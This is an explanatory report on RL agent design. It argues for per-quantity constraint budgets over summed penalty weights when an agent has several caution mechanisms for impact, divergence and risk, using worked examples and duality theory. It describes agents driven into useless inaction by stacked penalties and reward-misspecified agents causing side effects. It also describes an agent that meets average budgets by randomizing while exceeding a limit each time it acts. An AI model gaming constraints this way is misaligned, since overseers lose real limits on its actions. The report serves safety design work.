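# Constraint budgets instead of summed penalties for agents with several caution mechanisms

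## How an agent with several caution mechanisms comes to do nothing

A constraint budget is an upper limit on something designers want an AI agent to keep low, such as how much it disturbs its surroundings or how much risk it takes. More often, designers measure each such quantity, multiply it by a number and subtract the result from the agent's reward as a penalty. One penalty can work well, but penalties add up. With three, each of a sensible size, the total may match or exceed the benefit of every useful action, and the agent then does best by doing nothing. Budgets are a proposed remedy. Designers set a separate limit for each quantity, and the agent is as useful as it can be within all of them.

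In this report, a caution mechanism is any part of an agent's objective or training that holds it back from actions its designers judge risky, high-impact or unfamiliar. Stacked conservatism is the excess caution from several of these mechanisms acting together, beyond what the designers meant any one of them to cause.

### Policies, rewards and three kinds of caution

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent's policy is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward. A training algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) defines the return in the usual way, as the sum of all the rewards,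 with later ones discounted. In this report, usefulness (U) means the expected return.

Rewards tend to leave things out. *Impact Regularization* (Turner and Multicore) describes an agent that is rewarded for crossing a room. It earns more the sooner it arrives and loses nothing for making a mess, so its best policy is to sprint across and make a huge mess on the way.

An impact measure is a number for how much an agent's action changes the world, or changes what anyone can still achieve in it, compared with a baseline such as the agent's inaction. The side effects that such measures are meant to limit are more worrying when the agent is more powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that an AI with the goal of filtering spam from one account could achieve it by shutting down the entire internet. Nobody can list every such side effect in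 advance, but a general penalty for changing the world would cover the ones that nobody listed.

A second kind of penalty applies to divergence from a reference policy, a trusted behavior against which designers compare the agent's. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard way to obtain this policy when training language models. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers, and the model at that stage becomes the reference. They then train it further for reward while keeping it close to the reference. They usually track this closeness with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the agent comes to favor answers that the reference policy would seldom give.

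The third mechanism penalizes risk. Two policies can have the same average result even when one is much riskier. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) gives the example of an agent that runs car production. If its reward is the average number of cars, it has reason to make investments that raise the average but leave output very unpredictable. A penalty on the standard deviation of output, a measure of its spread, suppresses these gambles. Other designers measure risk as the probability of a particular bad event.

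### A weight or a limit

Suppose an agent has several such costs, c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, each an expected value under the agent's policy. The penalty method gives every cost a penalty weight wₖ, a fixed number, and trains the agent to

maximize U − Σ wₖcₖ

where the sign Σ stands for the sum over all the costs. The budget method gives every cost a limit bₖ, and trains the agent to

maximize U subject to cₖ ≤ bₖ for every k.

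A policy or plan is feasible if it stays within every budget, and exceeding even one rules it out, however useful it is. A budget binds when it changes which policy is best, and it is slack when the policy that would be best without it stays below it anyway.

The designer has to choose weights for the summed penalties or limits for the constraints. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which favors constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, argues that a weight has no meaning on its own. It only sets how much one cost matters relative to usefulness and to the other costs, all of which may have different units. A limit is in the units of the cost itself, so other people can read it, check it and dispute it. Weights are also slow to find. In one of the paper's examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. Reaching that level with a penalty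 took seven full training runs, each with a different weight, while a method that used the limit directly could do it in one. With several costs the search is even harder, because the right value for each weight depends on the others.

Even a single impact penalty can be hard to weight. Naiff and Goel (2023) note in *Low-impact agency* that the agent does nothing if the weight is too high and may cause the harm the penalty was meant to prevent if it is too low. The natural procedure is to start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does its job. This assumes that the agent changes smoothly from safe and useless to harmful and effective as the weight falls, and is both safe and effective at some weights in between. Naiff and Goel see no guarantee of this.

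### Four plans

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the trouble with several weights. An agent must clean up a company's customer records and can choose from four plans. The first is to leave the records alone. The modest plan merges exact duplicates. The thorough plan also repairs addresses and merges near-duplicates. The extreme plan rebuilds the whole database overnight by a method that no one at the company has used before. Each plan has a usefulness score and three costs.

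| Plan | Usefulness | Impact | Divergence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Thorough | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Extreme | 10 | 12 | 8 | 10 |

Without any caution mechanism, the agent picks the extreme plan. Suppose three teams each add one mechanism and test it separately. The first team puts a weight of 1 on impact, the second a weight of 2 on divergence, and the third a weight of 2 on risk. In all three tests, the extreme plan's score drops below zero and the thorough plan wins with a score of 3, ahead of the modest plan with 2, as each team had hoped.

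Then the company ships an agent with all three penalties at the weights the teams chose. The thorough plan now scores 7 − 4 − 4 − 4 = −5. The modest plan scores 4 − 2 − 2 − 2 = −2. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent does nothing.

| Plan | Impact penalty alone | Divergence penalty alone | Risk penalty alone | All three penalties | Budgets of 4, 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | feasible, 0 |
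| Modest | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | feasible, 4 |
| Thorough | **3** | **3** | **3** | −5 | **feasible, 7** |
| Extreme | −2 | −6 | −10 | −38 | over all three |

The last column shows the same four plans under budgets of at most 4 for impact, 2 for divergence and 2 for risk. The extreme plan exceeds all three. The other three plans are feasible, and the agent takes the most useful of them, the thorough one. It would have taken the same plan if the company had imposed any one of the three budgets alone.

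These budgets are just large enough to allow the thorough plan. With an impact budget of 3, the modest plan would have won, and with an impact budget of 1, only inaction would have been allowed. Budgets that are too tight can therefore make an agent too cautious, as can penalty weights that are too heavy.

### Reported cases

Something close to the middle of this story has happened in practice. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, to write social media posts about news articles. The reward for a post was typically between 0.1 and 0.8. Along the way they added penalties of 0.1 to 0.3 each for echoing the prompt, near-identical answers, repetition, certain telltale patterns and empty answers. A single post could incur several penalties at once, and their total then outweighed the reward. The model began echoing simple text, first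 its prompts, then the standing instructions it had seen throughout training, then any familiar wording.

Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60 to 75 percent and reworded the instructions that the model had been echoing. They now recommend keeping the total of all penalties below half of the typical positive reward. They leave experiments to separate the possible causes to future work, so their diagnosis rests on what they saw as the training runs went wrong. The work is also preliminary, and its penalties protected writing quality more than safety. Still, it clearly reports a case in which each of five penalties looked modest next to the reward, yet the model's safest course was to produce nothing of value.

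Their repair would work on the four plans too. If every weight is cut to a third of its old value, the thorough plan again scores 3 under all three penalties, the modest plan 2 and the extreme plan −6. But someone has to find out that a third is about right, and revisit the weights whenever a team adds or removes a mechanism.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies agents that make phone calls and resolve support tickets on a person's behalf. Such an agent should not keep calling a user who doesn't answer, or act before it has completed a required check, and a simple program can detect these bad moves as they occur. In one experiment, Li and Shi trained some agents with a penalty for bad moves but no reward for finishing the task. Success fell to zero in every training run, each of which started from a different random seed. The easiest way to avoid bad moves is to make no moves, a problem Li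 and Shi call the inaction trap.

The same study is good evidence that a penalty need not stop an agent from acting. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, Li and Shi kept the reward for success and added a penalty for destructive commands. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, and the agents issued about 13 productive commands per episode, compared with about 4 for agents without the penalty. Success rates were statistically equal, but both were so low, around one in ten, that a drop would have been hard to detect. On the simpler tasks, success stayed high and violations nearly vanished, but to achieve this Li and Shi also had to reward the compliant action and seed the training with a few demonstrations of it.

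Constrained training can also produce an agent that does nothing. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), an agent with a cost limit of 0.01 learned nothing about its task and ended up not moving.

### Where the idea comes from

Engineers had the budget formula long before anyone applied it to cautious AI. It is usually set in a constrained Markov decision process, a sequential decision problem in which an agent maximizes one reward while keeping the expected totals of other quantities within limits. The usual reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which considers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and optimizes one of them subject to inequality constraints on the others. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning adopted the framework. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning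 and Constrained MDPs* (2025) presents it with any number of constrained quantities, each with its own limit, and *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) already calls the limit a budget parameter. The limit applies to the total over a whole run, averaged over possible outcomes. An agent can therefore use up its budget in one step that adds a lot to the total or in many steps that each add a little, and a single unlucky run can exceed the limit.

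Research on low-impact agents led to the same choice. Armstrong and Levinstein used the penalty form, a goal minus a multiple of the impact, and much of the later work kept it. *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020), a forum post by the researcher Alex Turner, compares this with choosing the best plan whose impact lies within a fixed cap, which the post pictures as a search radius around inaction. Turner mostly favored the penalty because, he argued, it tends to keep catastrophic plans out of reach for longer as the designer allows more impact. He was considering a single impact measure with no other caution mechanism.

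Some methods for training language models already combine a weighted penalty with a constraint budget. One is Safe RLHF, a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. In the formulation given by *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the model maximizes a helpfulness reward minus a weighted KL divergence from the reference policy, while keeping the expected harmfulness of its answers below a threshold, which serves as the budget.

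The case for going further and giving every mechanism a budget depends on two questions. The first is whether budgets keep caution from compounding in general, or only in an example with four plans and convenient numbers. The second is what a company needs in order to divide its overall tolerance for trouble among impact, divergence and risk, since the example started with budgets of 4, 2 and 2 already set.

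## Why penalties add up while budgets overlap

Each added penalty lowers the score of every plan with a downside, but doesn't change the score of doing nothing. In the customer-records example, the thorough plan ranked first with any one of the three penalties, but any two together would have pushed its score below zero.

A budget removes some policies from the set that the agent may choose from, but it doesn't change the scores, so the remaining policies keep their ranking. Suppose a policy is the best of those within the existing budgets, and designers add another budget that it also meets. The set of allowed policies can only shrink, and this policy stays in it, so it is still the best. This argument assumes nothing about the shape of the usefulness function or the costs, so it isn't limited to the example with four plans. But it covers only budgets that the best policy already meets,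 and budgets that rule out different policies can still compound.

### Three mechanisms that measure the same thing

Overlap is easiest to see when all the mechanisms measure one quantity. Let x be the amount of some activity, such as the number of records an agent changes, in thousands, and let its usefulness be

U(x) = 10x − x²/2.

Each further unit of x adds 10 − x to usefulness, so returns diminish and reach zero at x = 10. An agent with no caution mechanism stops there. Now suppose an agent has three caution mechanisms and the cost in each is x itself.

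A penalty of weight 4 subtracts 4 for each unit of x. The agent increases x until the next unit adds only 4, which happens at x = 6. With a second penalty of the same weight, the penalties subtract 8 per unit and the agent stops at x = 2. With a third, they subtract 12 per unit, more than even the first unit adds, so x falls to 0. A budget of 6 also gives x = 6, but adding a second and third budget of 6 leaves x unchanged.

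| Number of mechanisms | Penalties of weight 4 | Budgets of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | x = 10, usefulness 50 | x = 10, usefulness 50 |
| One | x = 6, usefulness 42 | x = 6, usefulness 42 |
| Two | x = 2, usefulness 18 | x = 6, usefulness 42 |
| Three | x = 0, usefulness 0 | x = 6, usefulness 42 |

Several penalties on the same quantity act like one penalty with their summed weight, while several budgets on it act like the smallest one alone. Real mechanisms rarely measure exactly the same thing, but their costs often rise together, as they did in the four plans. The more closely their costs track each other, the more the penalties double-count and the budgets overlap.

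### Complementary slackness

Optimization theory expresses the same point in terms of weights, which makes it possible to compare budgets with penalties directly. The starting point is the Lagrangian, a single score that combines usefulness with all the budgets:

L(π, λ) = U(π) − Σ λₖ(cₖ(π) − bₖ)

Here π is a policy, and each λₖ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight of zero or more that the optimizer finds. Apart from the constants λₖbₖ, which don't depend on the policy, this is the summed-penalty objective with λₖ in place of wₖ.

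Let π* be the best policy within the budgets and U* its usefulness. For any multipliers λ, let d(λ) be the highest Lagrangian score that any policy reaches, whether or not it stays within the budgets. This score is an upper bound on U*, because at π* no cost exceeds its budget, so every bracket is zero or negative and subtracting it cannot lower the score. The optimizer looks for the multipliers λ* that give the lowest upper bound. The difference between that bound and U* is the duality gap.

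Suppose that the gap is zero. Then

U* = d(λ*) ≥ L(π*, λ*) = U* + Σ λ*ₖ(bₖ − cₖ(π*)) ≥ U*.

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so everything in between equals it too, and the sum must be zero. No term in the sum is negative, so each one is zero separately:

λ*ₖ(bₖ − cₖ(π*)) = 0 for every k.

This condition is called complementary slackness. For each budget, either the best policy uses it up completely or its multiplier is zero, so a budget with room to spare adds no penalty. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe derive the condition in the same steps for a minimization problem.

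With budgets of 6, 7 and 8 on x, the agent chooses x = 6 and the multipliers are 4, 0 and 0. The total weight on x is 4, the same as with a single well-chosen penalty, and adding a hundred looser budgets would not change it. If all three budgets are 6, the multipliers can be any three nonnegative numbers that add up to 4.

A budget's multiplier is also the rate at which usefulness rises as the designer loosens that budget. Raising the budget of 6 to 7 increases usefulness from 42 to 45.5, slightly less than the multiplier of 4 suggests, because returns diminish. Raising the budget of 7 to 8 instead leaves usefulness at 42. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove that the multiplier equals this rate for problems in which the best result changes smoothly with the limits. Three equal budgets of 6 do not meet that condition. Loosening one gains nothing, since the other two still hold x at 6, while tightening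 one lowers usefulness by about 4 per unit.

Complementary slackness depends on a zero duality gap, and with a short list of plans the gap is usually not zero. Suppose the company in the customer-records example had set budgets of 5, 3 and 3. The thorough plan, with costs of 4, 2 and 2, would have room to spare on all three. If complementary slackness held, all three multipliers would be zero, and the extreme plan would maximize the Lagrangian because it has the highest usefulness. But the budgets together rule out the extreme plan. A limit can therefore affect the agent's choice even when the chosen plan leaves room under it. The way to check is to remove the limit and see whether the choice changes.

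### Budgets that together allow nothing

Budgets on different quantities can rule out different plans, and then their effects do accumulate. Suppose the company's only alternatives to inaction are three new plans, each with a usefulness of 7. The unfamiliar plan repairs a few records with a procedure the reference policy would almost never use. The sweeping plan applies a standard procedure to the whole database. The unprotected plan applies a standard procedure to a few records without a backup. The budgets are again 4 for impact, 2 for divergence and 2 for risk.

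| Plan | Impact (limit 4) | Divergence (limit 2) | Risk (limit 2) | Over the limit on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 4 | 6 | 1 | Divergence |
| Sweeping | 9 | 2 | 2 | Impact |
| Unprotected | 4 | 2 | 7 | Risk |

Each budget alone allows two of the three plans, but together they allow none, so the agent leaves the records alone. This is stacked conservatism, even though no penalties are involved. Testing the mechanisms one at a time or in pairs would not reveal the problem, because any two of the budgets still allow one plan. The same construction works for any number of mechanisms. If each plan breaks exactly one limit and every limit is broken by at least one plan, the agent is left with no plan only when the last budget is added.

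Penalties let the agent act here, though that isn't clearly better. With the weights from the customer-records example cut to a third, the sweeping plan scores about 1.3, the unfamiliar plan 1 and the unprotected plan −0.3. The agent chooses the sweeping plan despite its impact of 9, because its low divergence and low risk make up for the impact in the sum. This may be what the company wants if the impact budget of 4 was only a rough preference, but if 4 was a real limit, the agent has gone to more than double it. With budgets, the agent stays idle until someone decides to relax one of them, so the conflict is at least visible.

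If budgets limit only average costs, an agent can also get around them by randomizing. It could pick the unfamiliar plan with probability 5/28, the sweeping plan with probability 8/28 and the unprotected plan with probability 5/28, and otherwise do nothing. Its expected costs are exactly 4, 2 and 2, and its expected usefulness is 4.5. It meets all three budgets on average but exceeds one of them every time it acts.

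### Is a budget just a penalty with the right weight?

The Lagrangian looks much like a sum of penalties, so a skeptic may see no difference between the two methods. If the multipliers are the right weights, designers could use them as penalty weights and skip the budgets.

For the original four plans, this objection is correct. Cutting the weights to a third brought back the thorough plan, and any other common factor between 1/12 and 1/2 would have worked too. In the one-variable example, three penalties give x = 6 whenever their weights add up to 4. Summed penalties could therefore produce the behavior the company wanted. The problem was that each team set its own weights as if no other mechanism existed.

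However, the corrected weights are right only for one combination of mechanisms. If the company keeps the reduced impact weight of 1/3 and later switches off the other two penalties, the extreme plan scores 10 − 4 = 6 and the thorough plan about 5.7, so the agent rebuilds the whole database overnight. An impact budget of 4 would have kept the agent to the thorough plan with or without the other mechanisms. The right weights also depend on the reward. If the usefulness of x rises to 20x − x²/2, a budget of 6 still gives x = 6, while a single penalty of weight 4 now gives x = 16.

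The two methods do agree on convex problems, an important class for which Ramirez and colleagues state the standard result. A problem is convex here if usefulness has constant or diminishing returns, each cost rises at a constant or increasing rate, and any mixture of two available choices is also available. If suitable multipliers exist, the best choice within the budgets also scores highest under penalties with those multipliers as weights. If returns strictly diminish, no other choice scores as high. By trying different weights, designers can then find every Pareto-optimal trade-off, meaning every outcome in which usefulness cannot rise without raising some cost. The one-variable example is of this kind, and a budget of b between 0 and 10 corresponds to a weight of 10 − b. But designers need to know the usefulness function to calculate that weight, and they rarely know it before training.

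Designers can also penalize only the excess over a limit. Such a penalty subtracts nothing while the cost stays within the limit, so several of them overlap as budgets do. In the one-variable example, a penalty of w for each unit of x above 6 gives exactly x = 6 for any w of at least 4, and adding more copies of the penalty doesn't change that result. If the penalty is instead w times the square of the excess, the agent always exceeds the limit, settling at x = 6 + 4/(1 + 2w), which is about 7.3 for w = 1 and 6.2 for w = 10.

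*CSPO* (2026), which proposes a method for safe reinforcement learning, describes how penalties on the excess over a limit generally behave. Smooth ones, such as squares, usually match the constraint exactly only as the weight goes to infinity. Some with a kink at the limit can match it at a finite weight, under additional conditions. In practice, both kinds often need large weights, which make training noisier and can make the agent overly conservative. Ramirez and colleagues exclude these methods from their criticism of fixed penalties because a penalty on the excess already contains the limit. The skeptic's objection is to fixed weights on the costs themselves.

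### A problem that no fixed weight solves

Outside convex problems, the right weight may not exist. Suppose, for example, that the modest plan has a usefulness of 3 instead of 4. Its costs are still exactly half those of the thorough plan, so if the penalties subtract k points from the modest plan, they subtract 2k from the thorough one. The modest plan beats inaction only if k is below 3, and it beats the thorough plan only if k is above 4. No weights satisfy both conditions, so no combination of penalties on these costs can make the agent choose the modest plan, but an impact budget of 3 does.

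Ramirez and colleagues give a continuous example with a single cost. An agent chooses a number x between 0 and π/2. They minimize cos x, which is the same as maximizing a usefulness of 1 − cos x, subject to the constraint

sin x ≤ ε

where ε is a budget between 0 and 1. Both usefulness and cost rise with x, so the best choice is to use up the whole budget, at x = arcsin ε. With ε = 0.6, this gives x ≈ 0.64 and a usefulness of 0.2.

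With a penalty of weight w, the agent maximizes 1 − cos x − w sin x instead. If w is below 1, the best choice is x = π/2, where the cost is 1, far over the budget. If w is above 1, the best choice is x = 0, where both cost and usefulness are zero. At w = 1 the two tie. No weight makes x ≈ 0.64, or any other point between them, the best choice. The Lagrange multiplier at the constrained solution is 0.75, but using it as the weight does not help. The constrained solution then scores −0.25, the lowest of all the available choices, while x = 0 scores 0 and x = π/2 scores 0.25.

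This happens because raising sin x adds almost no usefulness near x = 0, and each further increase of the same size adds more than the one before. An agent with a fixed penalty per unit of sin x therefore either keeps sin x at zero or raises it to its maximum. As the penalty weight falls below 1, the agent jumps from useless to over budget, skipping the safe and effective middle ground that Naiff and Goel doubted designers could count on. Penalizing only the excess over the budget solves the problem. With ε = 0.6, any weight above 2 on the part of sin x beyond 0.6 is enough.

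Here, the graph of the best achievable usefulness against the budget is a curve that sags below the straight line between its ends. Fixed weights can reach only the points where the curve touches its convex envelope, the outline of a string stretched tight over the top. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) notes the same restriction on one of its baselines, which tries five weights between 0.1 and 10 on an ethical reward. Another of its baselines sets budgets of 0.5 to 4 violations per episode.

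Abrupt jumps also occur in training, though they don't always have this cause. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 percent. They tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50 and 54 percent, and the six largest raised it to 75 percent or more. The weight that came closest to the target gave 74 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for a method that used the limit directly. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between the two groups might well have found a suitable weight, so the experiment is evidence that suitable weights are hard to find, not that none exists.

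*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports an even sharper jump. Its agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava and saving battery power. When the researchers summed the weighted rewards and penalties before computing advantages (estimates of how much better an action is than the average), a lava weight of just 0.01 brought lava visits close to their minimum, whether the battery weight was zero or 0.1. When they instead computed an advantage for each signal and then applied the weights, the agent reached the goal more often. With the battery penalty on, it also visited lava more at lava weights up to 0.5. Part of the jump therefore came from how the algorithm combined the signals, which is another reason a designer cannot infer the level of caution from the size of a weight.

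### Why a zero duality gap is not enough

The sine example has a duality gap. With ε = 0.6, the lowest ceiling that any multiplier gives is 0.6, while the best usefulness within the budget is only 0.2. The gap disappears if the agent may randomize and the budget limits only the average cost, because randomizing replaces the sagging curve with a straight line. The agent can then choose x = π/2 with probability 0.6 and x = 0 otherwise, which makes its average cost and average usefulness both 0.6.

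Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that something similar happens in constrained Markov decision processes generally. Their theorem requires that all rewards be bounded and that at least one policy meet every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The proof replaces each policy with its occupation measure, a record of how much of its time the agent spends taking each action in each situation, with later times counting for less. Usefulness and every cost are weighted sums over this record, and any mixture of two policies' records is also the record of some policy. The best achievable usefulness, as a function of the limits, therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points, and the duality gap is zero.

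Paternain and colleagues conclude that weights and limits trace the same Pareto front, though the relationship between a weight and its limit is complicated. This seems to support the skeptic. Two years later, however, the same four researchers published a counterexample to the idea that the weighted and constrained problems are interchangeable.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that monitors two sites, R₁ and R₂, from a base, R₀. At the base, it must move to one of the sites. At a site, it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. A minimum of one third at a site is the same as a budget of two thirds for time away from it. One solution is to choose between the two available options with equal probability at every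 step, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each place.

A designer who uses weights gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step at R₁ and λ₂ for each step at R₂.

| Weights | What the agent does | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Spends half its time at the base, the most it can | Missed, since the sites need two thirds in total |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stays at R₁ forever | Missed at R₂ |
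| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stays at R₂ forever | Missed at R₁ |
| Both exactly 1 | Anything, since every policy earns the same | Met only by chance |

The weights of 1 and 1 are the optimal multipliers, and the duality gap is zero. The agent earns 1 at every step whatever it does, and subtracting the two constants of 1/3 leaves an upper bound of 1/3, which is the share of time the best policy spends at the base. The multipliers give the correct maximum usefulness but don't identify a policy that achieves it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for the constrained problem is also optimal for the penalized one at the optimal multipliers. The converse is false because, in the monitoring problem, staying at R₁ forever earns the same penalized score as the policy that meets both requirements.

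*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on whether a single reward is enough for every task, explains where such ties come from. An ordinary decision problem with one reward always has a best policy that is deterministic, meaning that it never randomizes. A problem with budgets may have only randomized solutions. In the post's example, an agent in a left-hand state can stay, for no reward, or move right. Moving earns 1 of the main reward but −1 of a second reward, whose average must not fall below zero. An agent that starts in the right-hand state earns 1 of both. If only the first step counts and the agent starts on the left three times in four, always moving breaks the limit, and never moving gives an average main reward of 0.25. Moving one time in three meets the limit and gives 0.5. If the two rewards are instead summed with a weight of 1 on the second, moving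 and staying have the same score, so the agent has no reason to move one time in three rather than always or never.

The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move with equal probability, every strategy has the same expected result, but only an equal mixture is safe if the opponent can change strategy. Similarly, the solution to a constrained problem must be best at the optimal multipliers and must also stay within every budget, since the multipliers would otherwise rise. Fixed weights enforce only the first condition because they cannot rise.

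If only one policy is best at the optimal multipliers, it must be the constrained solution, and the corresponding fixed weights work. But Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect several policies to tie in many problems, because constrained problems often have randomized solutions. When policies tie, a small change from the exact multiplier can greatly change the agent's behavior. In the monitoring problem, the agent spends half its time at the base when the weights are 0.99, but raising one of them to 1.01 makes it stay at a single site. The researchers' remedy is to keep adjusting the multipliers while the agent is in use, so that it switches between policies and meets the requirements on average over time.

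The duality gap can be greater than zero when the designer is uncertain about the environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the designer knows a transition probability only to within a range and the limit must hold for the worst case. The gap closes only when the range shrinks to a single value. A designer who wants a budget to hold under such uncertainty therefore cannot rely on the zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues.

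A cleverer reward function does not remove the difference either. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that no single reward that depends only on the current state and action can express the task of maximizing one reward while keeping another above a threshold. The exceptions are cases where every policy meets the threshold, no policy gets above it, or the two rewards rank all policies identically. Their standard is strict because the single reward must rank all policies in the same order as the original task, not just agree on the best one. They chose it because training in complex environments seldom finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too. Under a weaker standard, which requires only that the desired policy be optimal, some reward exists for any deterministic policy whose choices depend only on the current state. But to write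 that reward, a designer may already need to know the policy that training was supposed to find.

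## Deciding which mechanisms should become budgets

A single badly chosen penalty can make an agent too cautious, even without stacking. In that case, replacing every penalty with a budget would be a lot of work for little gain. Designers therefore need to find out how much each mechanism reduces usefulness on its own and how much more the combination reduces it. They can then decide which mechanisms should become budgets, and whether the agent should maximize usefulness within those budgets or do something else.

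### Testing the mechanisms alone and together

The diagnosis compares runs of the same agent with no mechanism, with each one alone, with each pair and with all of them. Three mechanisms require eight runs. If a mechanism acts during training, designers have to retrain the agent for each run, preferably with several random seeds. If it only affects how a trained agent chooses actions, they can switch it off and repeat the test. They should run these tests in simulation, because an agent with few mechanisms may well choose something like the extreme plan.

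In each run, designers measure usefulness before subtracting any penalty, because adding a penalty can lower the penalized score even if the agent behaves exactly as before. The loss from a set of mechanisms is usefulness without any of them minus usefulness with all of them. In the one-variable example, the three penalties together caused about twice the sum of their separate losses, while three budgets together caused no more loss than a single budget.

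The next table gives invented losses for four agents, each with a usefulness of 100 before designers add any caution.

| Mechanisms switched on | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 10 | 10 | 70 | 3 |
| Divergence | 12 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Risk | 11 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Impact and divergence | 12 | 38 | 72 | 6 |
| Impact and risk | 13 | 35 | 73 | 8 |
| Divergence and risk | 13 | 40 | 9 | 7 |
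| All three | 14 | 90 | 75 | 100 |
| *Sum of the three single losses* | *33* | *33* | *80* | *9* |

Agent A loses barely more with all three mechanisms than with divergence alone, so the mechanisms mostly restrict the same behavior and there is nothing to fix. A total loss near 33 would suggest that each mechanism removes a different part of the agent's work, a loss the designers accepted when they added it. Agent B loses 90 with all three, and with pairs of mechanisms it already loses more than the two separate losses combined. Summed penalties usually stack this way, and budgets are most likely to help here.

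Agent C's trouble comes from the impact mechanism, and an equally strict impact budget would be no better. The agent that ended up not moving under a cost limit of 0.01 had no other limit. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* traces such cases to early training, when heavy penalties teach the agent to avoid most of its environment, so it learns from a narrow range of situations. Before loosening the mechanism, agent C's designers could therefore try introducing it later or more gradually.

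Agent D performs well with any two of the mechanisms but does nothing when all three are active. The unfamiliar, sweeping and unprotected plans produced the same pattern under budgets, so converting penalties into budgets may not help.

With ten mechanisms, testing every combination would take 1,024 runs. A smaller set of 22 runs tests the agent with no mechanisms, with each one alone, with all ten, and with all ten minus each one in turn. These runs show whether the total loss of usefulness is excessive and which removals restore it, but they may not identify which group of mechanisms is responsible.

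*REINS* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Its method changes a language model's internal activity to make it refuse harmful requests, using one component that suppresses harmful answers and another that strengthens explicit refusals. Suppression alone often failed to produce an explicit refusal, and strengthening refusals alone left many harmful answers. The combination did well on both measures but caused the largest loss of utility. This isn't enough to show stacking, because two components can reduce utility more than one does even when their losses only add up. The researchers then added a gate that controls which prompts trigger the intervention. The gate kept the safety gains and reduced the effect on the model's other behavior, so limiting when a mechanism applies can be an alternative to changing its form.

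### Costs that rise together

The costs themselves help explain why losses compound. Suppose the agent in the one-variable example has a second activity y with the same returns, so that its usefulness is

U(x, y) = 10x − x²/2 + 10y − y²/2.

A penalty of 4 per unit of x loses 8 points, and so does a penalty of 4 per unit of y. Together they lose 16, the sum of the two, because they hold back different activities. If both penalties are on x, they lose 32. If one is on x and the other is on the shortfall 10 − x, they cancel out and lose nothing.

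Designers can therefore record every cost for each plan or episode and calculate the correlation between each pair. For the original plans, excluding inaction, every correlation is above 0.99. For the unfamiliar, sweeping and unprotected plans, all three correlations are negative, between −0.36 and −0.63. Strong positive correlations suggest double-counting. When correlations are negative, budgets may rule out every plan. The sample should consist of behavior the agent might realistically choose, because a few disasters with high costs of every kind can make unrelated costs look closely linked.

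The design of two mechanisms is a poor guide to whether they overlap. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examines 11 directions in a model's internal activity that make it refuse more often when amplified. The directions came from different sets of prompts, and many were geometrically distinct. Yet amplifying each one raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, with much the same trade-off. The main difference was in how the model expressed the refusal. Two such directions in one model would look like separate safeguards but probably add much the same caution twice.

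When two costs are nearly the same, turning one of the mechanisms into a loose budget is safer than deleting it. The budget has no effect while the costs move together, but it still sets a limit if they diverge in a situation that the tests missed.

### Requirement or preference?

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a quantity should become a constraint if it is a non-negotiable requirement, one that must stay above, below or within a meaningful threshold. A penalty may be more appropriate for a soft preference or one objective among several.

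Suppose the company's contract allows it to lose at most one customer record in 10,000. A risk budget can express this requirement directly. The company may also prefer procedures its staff know, but accept an unfamiliar one if it brings a large enough improvement. A divergence penalty suits this preference well.

An agent can combine budgets and penalties. With budgets of 4 for impact and 2 for risk, and the old divergence penalty of weight 2, the thorough plan scores 3, the modest plan 2 and inaction 0, so the agent takes the thorough plan. But if impact also remains a penalty at its old weight of 1, the thorough plan falls to −1 and the modest plan only ties with inaction. Any remaining penalties still add up, so designers have to set their weights together.

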